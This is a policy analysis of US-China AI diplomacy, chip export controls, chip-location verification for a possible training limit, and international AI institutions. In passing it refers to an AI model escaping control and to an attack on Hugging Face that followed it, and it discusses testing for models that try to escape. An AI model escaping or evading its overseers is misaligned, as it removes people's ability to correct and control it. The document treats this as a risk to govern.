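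Even so, the two governments discussed AI alongside trade later that month, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. The Egyptian news site elbalad.news reported that Bessent later told Axios the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls, as well as cyber and biological attacks by non-state groups.

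The summit produced the firmest result of the year. The White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Both governments announced the arrangement, so the evidence for it doesn't come from only one side. But the Greek technology site InfoCom points out that they gave no starting date for the channel and did not say which incidents it would cover or what information they would exchange. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Washington would have to warn Beijing about an escape like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

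Trump ruled out a slowdown. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Afterward he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said he did not want to "open it up" to China. Most estimates are nearer seven months, but a president who believes the larger figure will think the United States has more to lose from a pause. This is the American reluctance in the example, and tighter controls would tend to increase it.

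### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, an exchange on keeping human judgement in command of the technology, and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

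The first item could reduce the risk of losing control without limiting development. If American testers found a reliable way to detect a model trying to escape, Chinese developers could use it too. But Bessent was describing plans, and it is unclear how much of the exchange has taken place.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its written account, the Chinese government also promised more cooperation on AI. The American government had not published its own account at the time of Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

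Bessent is the only source for the most specific result. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. According to the Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (volny.centrum.cz), China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no limits on military systems. The article also points out that human involvement could mean a commander approving a whole operation once or confirming every strike. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

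Trump then seemed to change his position on regulation. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or timing. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told Fox News both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. At his press conference he said that whoever won the race would win, which is hard to reconcile with a pause. Guardrails might eventually include a limit on AI development, but neither government had publicly offered one.

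### The remote access rule as a test

The timing of the November chip rule allows a weak test of the two views. BIS announced the rule days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. The Treasury, which was responsible for talking to China about AI safety, had therefore helped write a new restriction on Chinese AI in the same month.

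This does not seem to have damaged the talks, which suggests they did not depend on fragile trust. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi met Trump at the airport, an unusual honour, and his government still promised to cooperate on AI.

*Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a scandal in which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China, an accusation Beijing called groundless. MacCarthy expected the scandal to bring tighter chip controls but not to stop the safety dialogue. He opposes strict controls, so he had no obvious motive to play down the harm they do to diplomacy.

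Contact continued after the meeting. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), military officials from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss dangerous encounters at sea, and in early December Trump and Xi were days away from a fourth meeting. A planned agreement on preventing military accidents has moved slowly, partly because American officials disagree about it.

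All this is weak evidence that restrictions do no harm. China was hosting a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen and could not easily have snubbed one of them. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, thinks Beijing was also friendly because its officials believed Trump could stop further controls. If so, pressure made China more polite but not more trusting. A few weeks is also too short to show whether Chinese officials share less about their models, and nobody can observe how they would have behaved without the rule.

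The United States did not ask China for a pause at the Shenzhen meeting, so the meeting did not test whether China would accept one. The meeting would have looked much the same whether the rule had made China more or less willing to pause.

### What easing the controls can buy

The events of 2025 and 2026 suggest that easing restrictions can bring a response from China, especially as part of a deal. In the trade truce of November 2025, each government suspended a measure that hurt the other. This fits the view that countries should exchange concessions instead of making them in advance, but counts against the view that the controls have already done their damage and that lifting one gains nothing. The truce also shows that China has bargaining power, which weakens the claim that the United States has plenty of it to spare.

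Permission to sell the H200 was closer to a concession made in advance. The two governments agreed to AI safety talks about five months later, but the truce was already in place and the agreement followed a presidential visit, so the permission may have had nothing to do with it. The concession was also smaller than it seemed. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips because China is trying to build its own chip industry, and MacCarthy thinks the Chinese authorities prefer a temporary handicap to permanent dependence on the United States. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a concession China wanted more would restore trust.

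The claim that neither administration was seeking a pause has the strongest support. McGuire and his colleagues had rejected the idea of treating China as a partner. Bessent has since told Congress that keeping advanced chips from other countries is "very important" to American leadership in AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. He did not offer to lift the chip restrictions in return for a limit on AI.

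A supporter can reply that the controls give a later government something to offer Beijing in exchange for a pause in AI development. This is plausible, since Amodei is asking for a slowdown and VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But the bargaining power will shrink as China learns to make its own chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind, which would leave time for a change of policy. If Huawei's chips prove good enough for large training runs in 2027, a government that wanted a pause in 2029 would have much less to offer. A future government would also have to convince Beijing that it meant to exchange the controls for a pause, after its predecessors had spent years describing them as a way to win.

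### How chip-location checks could serve an agreement

Washington and Beijing need less trust if each can check what the other does. The Chip Security Act would have exporters track AI chips to catch smugglers, and a similar system could help inspectors verify a limit on AI development. The most practical way to locate a chip is to measure how long a signal takes to reach it and return.

Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server sends a message and the chip's reply arrives *t* milliseconds later, the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away, because the signal has travelled there and back. The nearest part of China that could hold a large data centre, the island province of Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds therefore cannot be in a large data centre in China.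 A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away.

Inspectors could use this in an agreement as follows.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret digital key that nobody can read out, and enters the chip in a register open to both governments.
2. The owner declares which data centre holds the chip.
3. A trusted server nearby sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its key, which proves that the right chip replied, and the server measures the delay.
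4. Inspectors add up the chips at each site and calculate the largest training run they could carry out.
5. They visit the site to see how its owner is using the chips, and look for any that have stopped answering.

Enforcing export controls takes little more than the third step, because officials only need to know whether a chip has left the country where it is allowed to be, but an agreement to limit AI needs all five steps. Measuring a signal delay of a few milliseconds can locate a chip within a region but not in a particular building, so inspectors would need trusted equipment inside each data centre.

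A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is being used for. At half their rated speed on 8-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in a little over a day. They could also spend that day answering customers' questions instead. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the work or some way to examine it, and companies would want to keep both the records and the work private.

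Missing chips would be another problem. If only 1 per cent of a million registered chips stopped responding in a year, inspectors would have to account for 10,000 of them. Most would probably have broken, but 10,000 working chips could form a secret cluster large enough to break the limit. Owners would have to hand over failed chips or let inspectors watch them being destroyed. Older chips without a protected key, and chips that never entered the register, would need ordinary inspections from the start.

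### Why China might refuse

Beijing would distrust a system built to enforce American export controls from the start. Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in 2025, and they could reasonably ask whether a chip that reports its location might also shut down on an order from Washington. The designers could leave out any such function, but China would need to examine the chip closely to be sure, and Nvidia might not want to reveal its designs.

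The register would also show where China's data centres are. Under the kind of deterrence Hendrycks and colleagues propose, a Chinese general could see it as a list of targets. The two governments might agree to reveal only the total number of chips in each region, but that would make a hidden cluster harder to find.

If an agreement required China to declare its chips, declaring the smuggled ones would give the United States evidence against the companies that bought them, while omitting them would break the agreement from the start. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, and Congress might not accept one for buyers it has spent years trying to catch.

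The most serious objection is that tracking exported chips is one-sided. American companies have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese competitors, much of it on chips that never left the United States, which the Chip Security Act would not cover. China would reveal where its chips are without learning anything about the larger American stock. A mutual limit would require American data centres to answer signals from servers that China also trusts, and to admit inspectors whom China had helped to choose. China would have to fit Huawei's chips with equivalent keys and let outsiders test them.

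Washington might refuse those terms before Beijing did. Trump has said he does not want to open up American AI to China, and companies that fear Chinese theft of their models would resist visits from Chinese inspectors. A neutral technical body could run the servers and report only violations, so that neither government saw the other's full records. Both governments would still have to trust the equipment, but engineers from each side could test it before either government gave up any chips or stopped any training.

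## What governments and research communities want from international institutions

A neutral technical body that located chips and reported violations would need members, money and legal powers. Governments and researchers disagree about whether any international institution should have such powers over AI, and they often have different tasks in mind. The table therefore separates five functions, ordered roughly from least to most demanding for governments. The effects in the last column are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

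| Function | What the institution does | Possible effect of chip restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Shared science | Experts from many countries assess the evidence together | Small, because most of the evidence is public |
| Common standards | Governments agree how to test models and what counts as safe enough | Blacklisted institutes are harder to include |
| Incident reporting | Developers and governments tell each other about accidents and escapes | A developer using smuggled chips has a reason to keep quiet |
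| Verification | Inspectors check that members keep their promises | Tracked chips are easier to count, but smuggled and domestic ones are harder |
| Binding limits on development | Members may not train or release certain systems | Restrictions can penalise countries that stay outside, or convince a restricted country that the limits are aimed at it |

International bodies already do some work on science, standards and incident reporting. None of them inspects AI developers or limits what they may build.

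### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The panel's 40 members come from every region and serve three-year terms independently of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who works on AI safety, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

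In its preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, the panel treated loss of control as a serious risk and found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users. The panel also warned that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late.

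*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries together about 10 per cent. This five-to-one ratio between the United States and China is much lower than the 16-to-one ratio between American companies and their Chinese competitors, partly because the two figures count different things. The panel concluded that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

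Bengio and Ressa made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This limits the panel to shared science, but it probably also protects the panel from disputes over export controls, since its members can report who has the chips without judging who should have them. The United States opposed the panel. When the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

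The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that it was open to all 193 UN members and that 163 sent delegations. The recurring themes were unequal access to AI, skills and infrastructure; human rights; the protection of children; and cooperation. Loss of control was not among them, even though the panel had just presented its findings.

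The consultation before the meeting may explain why. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, institutions and infrastructure) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This ranking is not surprising, because most UN members are developing countries with very little compute. It suggests that a UN institution that gave every country an equal vote would spend its first years on access to AI.

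The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more dialogue, in New York in May 2027. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) proposes a step-by-step plan for turning these meetings into a more lasting arrangement centred on the UN.

### The network of safety institutes

The institutes that test AI models for governments have their own network, which focuses on common standards. Ten members launched it in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested the same models together, in several languages, to see how much differences in method change the results. If one institute finds that a model tries to escape and another finds that it doesn't, governments need to know whether the model or the test was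 different.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's work is much the same, and the Trump administration may find it easier to stay in a network with a scientific name.

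China does not belong to the network. During the Geneva meetings in July, the Chinese research academy CAICT started its own initiative, asking organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity for evaluating models. This may soon lead to two sets of testing methods. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the United States and China might adopt different standards for AI agents. They also wanted more evaluators independent of the government institutes.

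### The American position

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American position at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*, 2026). He also recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" in Paris a year earlier (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

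President Trump returned to the subject on 19 November, telling Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI", his abbreviation for superintelligence. Reports differ on what he said just before that. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) and Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quote him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard has "robust regulation".

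The word matters because someone who opposes "globalist" regulation could still accept national rules or a deal between two governments, while an opponent of "robust" regulation would reject strong rules of any kind. Trump told the same audience that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and the next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi. These remarks fit "globalist" a little better. Either version rules out an international body with power over American companies.

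American domestic policy on frontier models is also voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on these models, twelve days after calling off the signing of a similar one. Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Because the US does not require its own companies to submit to inspection, it is unlikely to let foreign inspectors in.

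The US government accepts looser forms of cooperation. It endorsed the Delhi summit declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes this as a sign that the US may support voluntary, non-binding arrangements. The US has also agreed with China on a channel for reporting incidents.

Among international institutions, the Trump administration has worked hardest on Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed its San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. In the full text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce their policies for protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or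 control". They define these technologies mainly by what a hostile actor could gain from them. The definition mentions misuse but not AI systems that nobody controls. One of the five proposed working groups would deal with the security and resilience of superintelligence, and its members could choose to take up the subject.

Export controls help explain this choice of institution. To a government that sees AI as an advantage to guard, allies are useful because they can close the routes by which China gets chips. A universal body is much less attractive because it would include China. According to Hürriyet Daily News, Trump has warned that broad international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China.

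American controls also make it harder to win support for the coalition. In Delhi, the White House offered other countries "sovereign" AI built on American technology. *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (White House, 2026) presents this offer alongside the White House's rejection of global governance. Four months later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic cut off foreigners' access to two models in one evening. Many Pax Silica members have since wanted assurances that they will keep access to American frontier models.

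### China's complaint about exclusive blocs

China objects to restrictions and asks for international institutions in the same documents. Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after BIS tightened its chip rules, though officials must have drafted most of it earlier. The initiative opposes exclusive groups that keep other countries from developing AI. It also opposes creating barriers and disrupting supply chains through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", China's usual term for American sanctions and export controls.

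The complaint has hardly changed since then. Asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive blocs around it, Sky News Arabia reported. Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AI an "international public good". On that view, a country that withholds chips is depriving everyone else of something they have a claim to.

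China's main new institution is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later. The ministry calls WAICO an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes it as a way to shape the rules from outside the UN system, although Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing.

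WAICO's stated aims include more cooperation, wider access to AI technologies and services, and safe, ethical and trustworthy AI, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). These aims cover standards and perhaps shared science, but not inspections or limits on development. At the conference the next day, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years, which are mostly of interest to developing countries.

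Participants in the discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues thought WAICO, which had no Western members and few African ones, was for show and lacked clear commitments. In their view, China's real help to poorer countries has come through open-weight models. The criticism of WAICO, then a few weeks old, is fair, but the United States had not yet published a framework or roadmap for Pax Silica either.

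Sanctions may keep WAICO separate from Western institutions whatever it decides, because Russia and Iran have both signed its agreement. A Western company that discussed an unpublished safety method at a WAICO meeting would need legal advice about who was present, and many companies would rather not attend.

China's complaint also affects which binding limits it could accept. Xi says that AI must remain under human control, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. But Xi has not said which systems should be banned. If the chip controls stayed in place, a limit on training would preserve China's disadvantage, so Chinese negotiators would probably want to discuss both together. If they refused to separate the two, Washington could see this as obstruction even if China's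 interest in safety were sincere.

### Europe, Britain and India

The European Union wants more from international institutions than the United States does, but its official requests are modest. In its statement *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which a Commission official gave in Geneva, the EU asks for independent science, cooperation to avoid a "race to the bottom", timely sharing of information and preparation for cross-border problems. It insists that the UN panel work free of outside pressure. It does not ask for international inspections or a limit on training.

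The EU already has binding rules for its own market, including a requirement that developers of the most capable models report serious incidents. It may therefore see less need for a new treaty than for other countries to adopt similar rules. The EU, Britain and the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights in September 2024. That treaty is binding, but it covers how governments and companies use AI and does not limit how capable a system may be.

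Export controls have pushed the EU both toward technological independence and toward cooperation with the United States. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have capped chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members, which gave the EU another reason to invest in its own computing capacity, and the Geneva statement refers to "a sovereign AI ecosystem". Yet the EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026. In November the American official in charge expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the San Francisco Declaration within days, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Because the Netherlands enforces one of the most important technology barriers, Europe can hardly denounce such barriers as China does.

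Britain has focused on science and testing. It organised the first safety summit at Bletchley Park, funded an international scientific report led by Bengio before the UN had a panel, and now coordinates the institutes' network. In February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, but for nearly the opposite reason. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

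By signing the San Francisco Declaration, Britain accepted that economic security is "fundamental to national security" and that protecting sensitive technologies is a shared task. A country can hold this view and still want to test models with Chinese scientists, as Britain did when it invited China to Bletchley. Doing both becomes harder if the list of sensitive technologies grows to include testing methods, some of which show how to make a model behave dangerously.

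India signed the same declaration but has different priorities. According to Brookings, the Delhi summit moved the international agenda away from safety and towards the spread and use of AI. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute calls India the country that most confidently rejects the idea of AI as a race between two powers. India has reason to dislike technology controls, since nuclear exporters formed a cartel against countries like it after its first nuclear test in 1974. This time it seems to have decided it is better off inside the group of suppliers. For India, an institution is worth joining if it brings chips, investment and a say in the rules, which suggests it would accept voluntary standards and shared science long before inspections.

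### Countries that deal with both powers

Kazakhstan became a Pax Silica partner in June 2026 and a founding member of WAICO three weeks later. The Chinese foreign ministry's account lists Kazakhstan's minister for AI among the signatories, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes President Tokayev's hope that WAICO will become a leading institution. Neither organisation yet asks its members to do anything the other forbids, but that could change if the Pax Silica governments start to coordinate enforcement of their chip rules.

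Singapore has less freedom. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, promising to help protect sensitive technologies. Within days, the new American rule required a licence for every advanced chip sent there, except for some sales to American-owned companies. BIS still treated the country as a place from which sensitive technologies leak. Singapore has responded to this kind of pressure by making itself useful to both sides. It belongs to the institutes' network, and in 2025 it hosted the meeting at which Chinese and Western researchers agreed on priorities for safety research.

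Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO, need American licences for the same reason. The licence rule came four months after WAICO was founded, so it cannot have caused them to join. But each new restriction makes an organisation that promises access to AI more attractive, and a country that has invested in WAICO's standards will have less reason to adopt the Western institutes' standards.

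Several participants in the discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together harden the division into two blocs. They doubted that the UN would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific matters, such as how to respond to a problem in an open-weight model. One speaker thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions.

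### Inspectors, laboratories and certificates

Researchers who design institutions usually model them on existing ones, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most capable systems.

The IAEA came out of a bargain over trade, which the comparison usually leaves out by focusing on inspections. From 1957 it offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology, and those that took the help accepted checks on how they used it. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally sold nuclear equipment only to countries that open all their nuclear material to inspectors, with exceptions for the recognised nuclear powers and later for India. This export control supports inspections by giving countries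 access to the technology if they admit inspectors.

Under American chip controls, a Chinese developer cannot qualify for better chips by testing its models more carefully or letting anyone inspect its training runs. An IAEA for AI would need controls that a country can satisfy, and the United States would have to accept the same inspections if it wanted China to agree. Even then, the nuclear precedent is uncomfortable, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their weapons and many of the others have resented it ever since. dsj also pointed out that chips have far more legitimate uses than uranium.

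Others prefer the model of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" have little in common apart from the name. The European Commission has used the phrase for its planned large data centres, which are meant to make Europe more competitive. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a joint laboratory that works only on safety, but notes that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most needed, and that the companies might not trust it with their models. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI.

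The proposed institutions would affect the risk of losing control of AI in very different ways. A laboratory that built frontier models alongside existing developers would add one more developer that could make a fatal mistake. A safety laboratory might lower the risk for all developers, including Chinese ones if it published its results. A consortium that replaced all other frontier developers would leave only one that could make such a mistake, but it would require all the inspections and limits that governments currently reject, and it would concentrate a great deal of power.

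*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) takes aviation as its model instead. It would work in three steps.

1. An international body sets minimum safety standards for AI.
2. Auditors check whether each government enforces the standards on its own companies. They certify countries and do not have to inspect every developer.
3. Members refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and may refuse to sell them chips.

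This proposal makes the most use of export controls. It would turn them from a restriction on one rival into a penalty that any country can avoid by regulating its developers. The United States would fail the audit today if the standards required countries to mandate safety testing, because federal law does not. China requires tests before a service is released to the public, but auditors would have to decide whether tests that focus on political content should count.

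### What alignment researchers and Chinese scientists have signed

The best evidence of what alignment researchers want comes from the joint statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings of senior Western and Chinese scientists that began in 2023. Participants have included Stuart Russell and three winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize: Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University.

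Their statements cover most of the five functions. At the Beijing meeting that BAAI helped to host in March 2024, they proposed their red lines and asked that a country's access to global markets depend on whether its regulation met international standards, as judged by an international audit. Leading Chinese scientists therefore supported restricting trade for safety, as long as the restrictions depended on a country's conduct. In Venice that September, the group asked for agreements on reporting incidents and registering models, and for research on how to verify claims by developers and governments. In Shanghai in July 2025, they also asked for a body to coordinate national safety authorities.

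None of these statements takes a position on American chip controls, which is probably one reason people from both countries could sign them. The meetings are by invitation, so they show what some eminent scientists agree on, not what researchers in the field think overall.

Alignment researchers disagree about which international institution they want. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, Amodei wants democracies to agree on standards first while they keep chips from China, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats of sabotage. Their views on export controls follow fairly closely from this choice. Those who want a universal treaty need China to join it, while those who expect the leading developers to slow down together want China to stay behind in AI.

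Few surveys cover attitudes to institutions. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers, who placed high trust in international and scientific organisations to manage AI in the public interest and little in national militaries. The survey predates the chip controls and ChatGPT, and only about one in six of those invited replied. In a larger 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted more priority for safety research, but that result does not show whether they would accept inspections.

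Chinese AI scientists also disagree. Yao and others who signed the joint statements treat loss of control as a serious danger, whereas the state-affiliated think tank that ranked it a medium-to-low priority does not expect it soon. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in the July discussion thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of AGI, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. Scientists in China seldom criticise government policy openly, so the public record may make them look more united behind official institutions than they are.

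### International relations scholars

Scholars of international relations tend to ask which governments would obey an institution before they ask what it should forbid. Many doubt that AI will have a single central agency. Roberts, Hine and colleagues argued in *Global AI governance* (2024) that great-power rivalry makes a new central body unlikely to work, and that strengthening the existing, overlapping institutions would be better. Klein and Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment likewise expected a "regime complex", a loose collection of bodies with different members and tasks.

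A loose collection of international institutions has advantages when governments use export controls against each other. If talks about chips collapse, a scientific panel in Geneva can go on meeting. But nobody in such a system can stop a dangerous training run. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compared central and scattered arrangements and found that a central body can have more authority and save members from duplicated work, but that it may be slow and brittle, and that strict rules may keep important countries from joining.

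Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) focuses more on inequality between countries, because chips and AI capabilities are concentrated in the United States and China. From this point of view, a US-China agreement on loss of control might be useful but still leave most countries with rules they had no part in writing.

### Researchers on present harms and researchers from poorer countries

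Researchers who study the harm AI already does often distrust institutions built around a future catastrophe. They want regulators to address discrimination, surveillance, false information and the treatment of workers. In a UN News interview republished by allAfrica, Ressa calls the spread of lies through social media an "information Armageddon".

Concerns about present harms and loss of control partly overlap. In September 2025, Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines in a speech at the UN. More than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, signed the call, which asked governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. Governments have not come close to meeting the deadline.

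*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, opposes policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which would include many export controls and most plans for worldwide verification. It argues that such policies concentrate power and leave society with fewer defenders when a system does get out. It recommends building resilience instead, such as through better computer security. This argument depends on AI advancing slowly enough for institutions to adapt, an assumption that the rapid progress of 2026 has made riskier.

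Another worry is whether international institutions are independent. A week after the UN panel's report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. The UN's telecommunications agency has also set up a commission whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It may be good at getting people online, but it is badly placed to judge the safety of its own members' systems.

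Researchers from poorer countries share many of these concerns and also ask who gets to take part. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) calls for an African AI safety institute, tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. Testing in these languages matters for safety as well as fairness, because a safeguard tested only in English may fail in Hausa. The UN panel found that developers train current models for only a small fraction of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

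They disagree about access. Gomes, writing from Brazil, wants countries without frontier developers to have a legal, supervised way to use advanced models. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, warned in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that technology from foreign companies can be a form of domination. Someone who agrees with her would say that cheap Chinese models and American cloud credits both create dependence, and that neither WAICO nor Pax Silica solves this. The UN panel took a position between Gomes and Birhane, attributing the AI divide to a lack of influence over how AI develops as well as a lack of access.

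To these researchers, export controls are mostly a burden imposed by others. A university in Jakarta that waits months for chips has less capacity to test models in Indonesian, which slightly weakens the shared science and common standards that would help detect dangerous systems. Each university loses little, but few places outside the two leading countries can do this work at all.

In the table, "no proposal" means that the government's official texts discussed here contain none. The entries for research communities describe the more common view in each community, which some of its members dispute.

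| | Shared science | Common standards | Incident reporting | Verification | Binding limits on development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Voted against the UN panel | Voluntary only | Agreed a channel with China | Rejects global oversight | Opposed |
| **China** | In favour, through the UN and WAICO | In favour, if it helps write them | Agreed a channel with the United States | No proposal | Calls for human control but names no limit |
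| **European Union** | Strongly in favour | In favour, with binding rules at home | In favour | No proposal | No proposal |
| **United Kingdom** | Strongly in favour | Coordinates the institutes' network | No proposal | No proposal | No proposal |
| **India** | In favour, with stress on development | Voluntary | No proposal | No proposal | No proposal |
| **Singapore** | In favour, and brings both sides together | Member of the institutes' network | No proposal | No proposal | No proposal |
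| **Kazakhstan** | In favour, through WAICO | Works with both blocs | No proposal | No proposal | No proposal |
| **Alignment researchers** | In favour | In favour, and mandatory | In favour | In favour | Mostly in favour, but divided on how strict |
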